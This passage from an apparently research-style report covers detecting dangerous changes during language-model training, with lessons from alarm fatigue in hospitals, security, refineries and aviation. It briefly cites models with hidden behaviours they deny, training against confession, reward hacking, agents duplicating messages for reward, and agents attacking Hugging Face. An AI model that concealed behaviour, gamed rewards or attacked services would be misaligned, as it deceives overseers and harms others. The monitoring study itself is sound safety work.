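Investigators can also sort alarms by recognising harmless changes they have seen before. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measures *susceptibilities*, which show how strongly each component of a model would respond if a particular piece of text became more common in the training data. Inputs with similar susceptibilities formed groups, such as repeated phrases that call for induction, and much the same groups appeared in four training runs with different random seeds. An investigator could therefore compare a new alarm with changes from earlier runs. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) notes that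 earlier work had established the usefulness of susceptibilities only in very small language models.

The weakness of this order is that someone has to choose the test inputs. A change that affects none of them can't be ranked and may not set off the alarm at all. In the blog post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a co-developer of the spectral signal acknowledges that every interpretable method for detecting transitions has this problem. A small random sample is enough for the simple data in most experiments, but the author does not expect it to be enough for larger models. One reader asked how anyone would know that examples of blackmail, goal-seeking and awareness of being tested cover every skill involved in scheming. The author offers no solution in the post but hopes to borrow one from quantum chemistry, where a poor choice of mathematical building blocks can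 completely hide the breaking of a chemical bond.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a change affects one input in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no affected input. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 inputs. Choosing inputs deliberately is more efficient, but only for dangers that someone has thought of.

Kempf and colleagues encountered this problem with a model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Neither of their two methods detected the assumption from the model's answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Few of the prompts called for an answer that would reveal it, and the answers never stated it. Both methods instead found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers. The researchers think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

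A reasonable compromise is to group alarms by the inputs they affect, rank the groups by how relevant those inputs are to known dangers, and set aside some time for randomly chosen alarms. The random choices help because the rest of the scheme depends on guessing correctly what danger will look like.

### Sorting by language models

A language model could in principle read the affected inputs, compare the answers of the model being trained before and after the change, and decide whether a person needs to review the alarm. No published study seems to have measured how often such a system would misjudge alarms from training. Studies of language models on related tasks provide only indirect evidence.

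*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare a model's attempts at the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning, in 30 pairs, and to label the changes in behaviour. The researchers concluded from this and other evidence that the model had learned legitimate exploration rather than reward hacking. Thirty pairs are enough to find common changes, but a behaviour that occurs in 1% of attempts would be absent from all 30 about 74% of the time.

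*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined language-model summaries with automatically extracted features. Through one feature, the researchers found that agents were sending duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward. They also found that some features were easy to interpret but not useful, and they left monitoring live runs to future work.

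An automated investigator's success may depend on how the model acquired its problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an investigating agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours that they don't admit to when asked. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Additional training against confessing made the task harder still. An error rate measured on one kind of implanted behaviour may therefore underestimate the rate for another.

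*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports error rates for a set of computer security alerts. GPT-5 correctly identified all 30 false alerts and 4 of the 5 real ones, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini recognised only 14 of the false alerts. Five real alerts are too few to estimate the detection rate with any precision.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a larger test with less encouraging results. A language model closed about 90% of false alerts, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it a real attack. If a model sorted the alarms in the running example equally well, about 10 false and 1.3 to 1.7 true ones would remain. Precision would be 11% to 15%, and total detection would fall to between 43% and 58%. Training alarms are very different from security alerts, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict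 performance.

Automated judges can also overlook obvious damage. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes two trained checkpoints that produced invalid Python code in about two thirds of attempts. With one attempt per task, a judge's scores for the original model and a damaged checkpoint differed by 16 percentage points. With 128 attempts, they differed by only 0.7 points, although running the code still showed a gap of at least 15. This was a single incident, but it is a good reason to use direct tests wherever they exist instead of relying on a judge's overall score.

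The available evidence supports using language models to suggest how to group alarms and in what order to investigate them, but not letting them close alarms unchecked. Kempf and colleagues likewise say that their methods have not been tested enough to serve as standalone safety audits, and their framework can't measure how many differences the methods miss.

### Recording every outcome

Suppose two developers each confirm two dangerous transitions, one after investigating 20 alarms and the other after investigating 2,000. The first developer's alarms have a precision of 10% and the second's 0.1%, but if they record only the confirmed dangers, their records look identical. A developer can learn the base rate only by checking transitions and recording every result, including the harmless ones.

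Even a complete record of investigations can be misleading if people investigate only the alarms that pass the second test. Medical researchers call this *partial verification*, and Fanshawe and colleagues warn that it biases estimates of a test's accuracy unless analysts correct for it. In the running example, investigators would examine about 7 alarms and learn nothing about the 96 that the second test rejected.

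The team can correct for this by investigating a random sample of the rejected alarms. If it examines 10 of the 96, each represents 9.6 alarms in the estimate. If all 10 are harmless, up to 26% of the rejected alarms could still be dangerous at 95% confidence. After ten similar runs with no dangerous cases among 100 sampled alarms, that limit falls to 3%. The ten extra investigations take 200 hours per run and double the workload.

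These results describe only transitions that set off the first alarm. To estimate how common dangerous transitions are overall, the team has to either sample some transitions that didn't set it off or divide the number of dangerous ones found by a detection rate measured elsewhere. The second option takes less work, but the detection rate would have to come from models with deliberately implanted problems, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

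A useful record contains the readings, the rule that fired, the affected inputs, the result of each test, the hours spent and the verdict, with "unexplained" as a separate verdict. If investigators count unexplained changes as harmless, their estimate of the base rate of harmful changes will be too low. They should also keep the checkpoints from before and after each change so that they can revise the verdict if the model later misbehaves.

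The same records could eventually train an automated sorter. *CORTEX* describes a security system that imitates analysts' past decisions and closes alerts it classifies as benign, and says that such systems reportedly reduce work and miss few attacks. But a sorter trained on investigators' verdicts will also learn their mistakes. If they have repeatedly dismissed one kind of dangerous transition as harmless, the sorter will close those alarms too, and investigators will see them only in random checks.

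## What other fields have learned from alarms that are usually wrong

The calculations so far assume that investigators give every alarm the same attention, however many earlier ones proved harmless. *Alarm fatigue* is the decline in people's response to alarms after many have proved false or unimportant. If alarm fatigue is strong, an alarm with a precision of 2.6% is less useful than its detection rate suggests, because an investigator may dismiss a true alarm. There seem to be no published studies of alarm fatigue among people who monitor training runs, but hospitals, security teams, refineries and air traffic controllers have worked with unreliable alarms for decades.

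### Alarms in intensive care

Monitors in an intensive care unit track each patient's heartbeat, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raise an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range or the heart's rhythm changes. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five such units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. There were 381,560 audible alarms, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

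Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of rhythm disturbance and found that 88.8% were false. They could usually be certain because they could check other evidence. If a patient's heart has really stopped, for instance, blood pressure falls to almost zero at the same moment. When pairs of annotators judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%, and only 15 of the 12,671 were impossible to classify.

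One patient with an unusual heart signal produced 45% of these alarms, so that patient affects the 88.8% figure nearly as much as all the others combined. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Only 9% of the false alarms occurred when the signal was poor. More often, the software failed to use good information it already had. The monitors recorded the heart's electrical activity from seven angles, called leads. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. In one case, six leads appeared to show a dangerous rhythm while the seventh showed a normal one. Drew and colleagues think the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth.

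Many other alarms were correct but required no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues counted these separately from false alarms at a children's hospital. They call an alarm *valid* if it correctly describes the patient's condition and *actionable* if it also calls for treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable, so most of the needless alarms were what this report calls benign. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable, so most were noise alarms. Better sensors would therefore have helped the ward much more than the intensive care unit.

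The largest group in San Francisco, about 855,000 alarms, was for premature heartbeats. In the late 1960s, doctors believed that these beats led to fatal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. For some twenty years, hospitals had responded to correct alarms with treatment that could kill patients, and they learned this only by comparing outcomes. The monitors still produced these alarms in 2013, although the San Francisco hospital had silenced them.

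### Whether false alarms slow people down

In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, as Drew and colleagues recount. One death isn't enough to tell how much earlier false alarms affect people's responses. That requires comparing responses after many false alarms with responses after few.

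Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in when a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room. They then compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Setting | Earlier nonactionable alarms | Modelled response time | Observed median | Time by which nurses had answered 75% |
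| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 2.8 min | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 5.3 min | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 8.5 min | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response times rise steadily in both settings, which is what alarm fatigue would produce. The observed times fit this pattern less well. On the ward, the median was shortest after 80 or more alarms, and the delay appeared only among the slowest responses. The corresponding group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms.

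The study also can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delay. A child whose monitor goes off 80 times in two hours may be more restless or more ill, and the nurse may be busier. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for such differences. Some of the delay may also have been sensible, because a nurse who has checked a child five times and found a loose sensor each time has good reason to finish another task before checking again.

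A larger study at the same hospital, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), again found that nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. But nurses reached the patient in about a minute for the 50 critical alarms among the 11,745, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), so they evidently had other ways of telling which alarms mattered. Part of the difference in response times could come from the definition, if this study, like the earlier one, counted an alarm as actionable when it led to treatment. A nurse who arrives at once is more likely to find something to treat than one who arrives after the reading has returned to normal.

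Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. They estimated that 100 additional alarms per hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and by about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. So staff under pressure seem to have neglected mainly the alarms marked as less important. This works only if the severity labels are right, and confirming an alarm does not mean that staff examined the patient.

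The hospital evidence is consistent with alarm fatigue but does not establish how strong the effect is. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no good estimate of how fatigue varies with the number of alarms, and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue.

### What hospitals have tried

A short delay removes alarms for events that end on their own. Data on ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, illustrate how to choose the delay. Drew and colleagues found 168 real episodes, excluding one patient whose implanted device kept ending them. Only 25 lasted at least 10 seconds, and 12 of those lasted at least 30. A 30-second delay would remove 93% of the alarms, all for episodes that treatment guidelines say are too short to need drugs. But all 12 of the long episodes were cardiac arrests, and help would have come 30 seconds later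 in each, so Drew and colleagues reject this delay as too extreme. A 10-second delay would still remove 85% of the alarms.

For another signal, which indicates poor blood supply to the heart, they recommend waiting a full minute before sounding an alarm. The condition has to last that long to meet the diagnostic criterion, and 91% of the 6,196 alarms were shorter.

There is much more evidence on how many alarms delays remove than on what happens to patients. Drew and colleagues cite a calculation that lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of them. The calculation used stored recordings, so it couldn't show whether any patient would have been harmed. *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* (2016), a study of newborn intensive care, warns that averaging the readings over a longer period also reduces alarms but may hide real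 changes in a baby's oxygen.

Fitting alarm limits to the individual patient can eliminate many alarms at once. One patient in the San Francisco study had a persistent irregular rhythm with an average rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute, while the monitor's default limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms per hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the software should detect such cases and offer a higher limit, then offer to restore the old limit once treatment has lowered the heart rate. Otherwise the higher limit would stay in place after the patient recovered, and the monitor would miss a relapse.

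Some alarms can be silenced altogether. The hospital turned the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a slower disturbance, into a silent message, which would remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. The change was justified because about 95% of these alarms were false, the guidelines recommended no treatment even for the true ones, and none of the 4,361 alarms had accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

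Other alarms report events that should have been logged silently instead. The American health research agency AHRQ (2024) describes monitors that parents use at home for babies with a chronic lung disease. A severe fall in blood oxygen needs an immediate response, but brief, mild falls are individually harmless, and only their overall pattern helps doctors decide on treatment. The alarm limits are set to alert parents to every mild fall so that they can write it down. A log would provide the same information without waking anyone.

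Hospitals usually combine several of these measures. In one children's heart unit, staff maintained the sensors better, adjusted limits and delays, silenced alarms that needed no response, and sent the rest to different people according to urgency. Philips (2026) reports that alarm notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years, with no increase in safety events. But Philips sells patient monitors, and the unit made so many changes that it is unclear which of them worked. Safety events are also rare enough that a small increase would be hard to detect. A review by Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, also associates combined programmes with fewer nonactionable alarms and safer monitoring.

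Telling staff to respond better seems to achieve less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual and to 47% afterwards. They still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Better sensors can't prevent every false alarm in computer security, because harmless activity can also be unusual. If a company's server sends out a huge amount of data at three in the morning, an anomaly detector should flag it, but the cause could be a thief copying files or the first run of a new backup program.

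In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions when it had succeeded in so many other fields. They argue that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble earlier examples. An anomaly detector has the harder task of learning only what normal activity looks like and treating everything else as suspicious. This would make sense only if its examples covered all normal activity, and ordinary network traffic varies too much for that.

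Even a perfect anomaly detector reports only that something is different, while the person who receives the report needs to know whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson call this the *semantic gap*. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A false alarm uses up an analyst's time, whereas a shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book. Axelsson's calculation shows how quickly false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare.

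They advise choosing a specific kind of attack, explaining why it should look different from normal activity, and examining what the detector responds to instead of just reporting its error rates. An alarm on the LLC has the same gap, while an alarm for a known circuit has a smaller one but covers only that circuit.

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centres, where analysts examine alerts. Participants attributed many of their false alarms to *benign triggers*, events that matched the detection rule but had a legitimate explanation within the organisation. These are the equivalent of benign alarms in model training. To dismiss one, an analyst needs to know the organisation, for example that the finance department runs an unusual program at the end of each quarter. The study relies on analysts' accounts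 of these alarms and does not measure how many attacks they miss because of them.

### Too many true alarms at once

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows that alarms can overwhelm people even when they are not false. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning. A valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up behind it. The liquid overflowed into the system that carries waste gas to the flare and escaped through a broken pipe. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds.

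Most of these alarms presumably reported something real, since one fault in a refinery disturbs pressures, levels and temperatures in many places. But nobody could read them at that speed, let alone work out their common cause. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control-room displays also gave no overview of the process, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. IChemE, the institution for chemical engineers, concludes that every alarm should have a documented response and that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can monitor.

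Engineers turned such lessons into two widely used standards. One is EEMUA 191, a guide that a British-based association of equipment users first published in 1999. Under this guide, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable in normal operation, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The guide recommends no more than about ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major disturbance. The American standard ISA-18.2 (2009) gives similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day as a comfortable load and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. Engineers are supposed to write down what the operator should do about each proposed alarm, and delete the alarm if there is nothing to do.

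The limits per operator would be misleading for training. The running example's 103 alarms over 13 weeks average little more than one a day, which would be exceptionally quiet for a refinery. But a refinery operator may deal with an alarm in five minutes, so one every ten minutes takes up half of a shift. In the example, each alarm takes 20 hours to investigate, so two full-time investigators can examine only about half of them.

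The requirement for a written response is easier to apply. If a developer can't say what anyone would do when a certain reading moves, that reading should go into a log instead of triggering an alarm. Limits on alarm floods are relevant too, because one transition can set off alarms on many components at once. But someone who suppresses a flood has to choose which alarm to keep. Refinery engineers can do this because they know how the plant works and can predict which alarms will follow from which fault, while nobody understands the workings of a language model that well.

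### Air traffic controllers and the boy who cried wolf

Results from air traffic control are the best reason to doubt that false alarms always slow people down. Controllers see a *conflict alert* when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 of these alerts at five American facilities. They used radar records to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft came too close.

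In a study of air traffic control alerts that warn of conflicts between aircraft, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to true ones and no slower to do so, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. This suggests that the false alerts had not taught them to ignore the system. Controllers often acted before an alert appeared because they had already seen the conflict on radar.

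This is good evidence that a high share of false alarms need not do any harm, but it may not generalise. Only five facilities contributed different rates, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A 47% false alarm rate also means that more than half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than for most of the alarms discussed in this report. Controllers could also see the traffic for themselves, so they could respond to a conflict without having to believe the alert.

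Other studies found much worse rates for aviation alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on how often controllers responded, so true alerts that controllers wrongly ignored could have inflated them. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 alerts from West African airspace over 11 months and classified 313 as false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system combined position data from several sensors incorrectly. The finding of Wickens and colleagues does not show that controllers would keep responding to such a system.

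### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes two ways people can depend on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance* means assuming all is well while it is silent, and so paying attention to something else. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and misses tend to reduce reliance. An operator whose alarm often misses problems will keep checking the raw data even if the alarm is always right when it sounds.

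Controllers who act before an alert appears aren't assuming that all is well when there is no alert, which may be why false alerts did so little damage. A nurse outside the room can't see the patient, so she depends on the monitor to know both when the patient is fine and when to go in. If she stops believing the alarm, she has no other way to know that she is needed.

Reliance is likely to be the more serious problem in training, because silence will nearly always seem justified. In the running example, the alarm stays silent at about 9,897 transitions, of which an average of 0.3 are dangerous. A developer who trusts silence will be right about 99.997% of the time, but would be right almost as often with an alarm that never fires. Developers therefore can't tell a good alarm from a useless one by how often silence turns out to be safe.

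Someone would also have to notice the misses before they could reduce reliance on the alarm. A nurse soon finds out if a monitor stays silent during a cardiac arrest, but a developer may never discover which transition gave a model a harmful tendency. Developers might then run fewer behavioural tests because the alarm had been quiet for weeks, and an alarm meant as an additional safeguard would have replaced a better one. They can prevent this by scheduling the tests in advance and keeping to the schedule whether or not the alarm fires.

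### How far the comparison with training goes

Alarm fatigue seems to combine overload and disbelief. A nurse with two patients like those in San Francisco would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. An investigator who gets 103 alarms in 13 weeks won't suffer from noise or constant interruption, so disbelief is the greater danger. At a precision of 2.6%, there is a 59% chance that the first 20 alarms are all false. Someone who had spent 400 hours investigating them couldn't tell from experience whether the alarm was working as designed or was worthless, and might understandably investigate the 21st less carefully.

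Hospitals can use data to correct false impressions of their alarms. Drew and colleagues collected judgments on more than 12,000 alarms in a month, and clear physical evidence settled almost every case. Everyone also agreed beforehand on what a cardiac arrest is. Model training provides few runs to study and even fewer confirmed dangers, and investigators may call an alarm harmless only because they didn't know what to test. If a harmful tendency appears months later, after the model's release, perhaps no one will connect it with the dismissed alarm.

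A hospital can also use the same monitors for years on patients whose hearts work in the same way, but AI developers change the model, the data and the training method from one run to the next. Howe's alarm for grokking stopped giving useful warning after a single change in how the experiment treated the size of the weights. Security teams face a similar problem when attackers change their methods, though the teams see enough traffic to notice many of the changes.

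The remedies that reduce noise carry over best to model training. Many of the false alarms in San Francisco came from software that missed a heartbeat visible in at least one of the seven leads, and an engineer can likewise check a suspicious LLC reading against repeated measurements and other signals before alerting anyone. Delaying an alarm also works, as long as the delay is short compared with the lead time. Developers can fit limits to each component and stage of training, as hospitals fit them to each patient, but in both settings a limit that keeps adjusting to recent readings will treat a slow, harmful change as normal.

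Model developers would find it harder to copy the way hospitals get rid of benign alarms. The San Francisco hospital could silence an alarm because guidelines and thousands of cases showed that nothing needed to be done. A developer could do the same for the formation of induction heads, which researchers understand well, but has no comparable evidence about unfamiliar circuits. Doctors needed two decades and a clinical trial to discover that treating premature heartbeats did more harm than good, even though hospitals had plenty of patients and knew who died. It is safer to move unfamiliar changes from the alarm to a log, where someone can still find them later.

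### Going back to saved checkpoints

Training has a great advantage over all of these fields because developers can return to an earlier state of the system. A hospital can't restore a patient to the condition of an hour ago, so any delay in an alarm may do irreversible harm. If a developer waits 2,000 steps for two more readings to confirm an alarm in a run of 100,000 steps, they can go back to the checkpoint before the change and lose only about 2% of the run's computation. Longer delays are therefore much more acceptable in training than in intensive care.

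Checkpoints also let developers find out what happens when nobody responds to an alarm. Stored hospital recordings show which alarms a longer delay would remove, but not how patients would have fared if nurses had come later. A developer can resume training from a checkpoint where an alarm fired, let the change continue on an isolated computer, and test the result. Repeating this several times, with the data in a different order each time, would also show whether the change happens reliably or was an accident of one run.

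If a finished model turns out to have a harmful tendency, its checkpoints can help show when the tendency first appeared. With 1,000 checkpoints, a developer can find the first appearance in about ten tests by starting with the middle checkpoint and repeatedly halving the range, provided the tendency stays visible once it has appeared. The developer can then check whether the alarm fired around that time and what the investigators decided. Even a harmful tendency discovered too late therefore provides a labelled example, which can reveal misses as well as false alarms.

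Developers could also use old checkpoints to counter investigators' disbelief in alarms. If they secretly added ten cases from models with deliberately induced problems to the 103 alarms in the running example, the share of true cases the investigators see would rise from 2.6% to about 11%. The developers would also learn how many of the ten the investigators recognise. Investigating the added cases would take 200 hours, at 20 hours each. Induced problems may also be easier to recognise than natural ones, so a good score would not prove that the investigators can find natural problems.

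All of this depends on what the developer has kept. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints need 2 petabytes. Resuming training properly also requires a record of the state of the training process. Restoring an earlier checkpoint can't undo anything the model did outside its training environment. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, doing so would have changed the agents but not repaired the damage.
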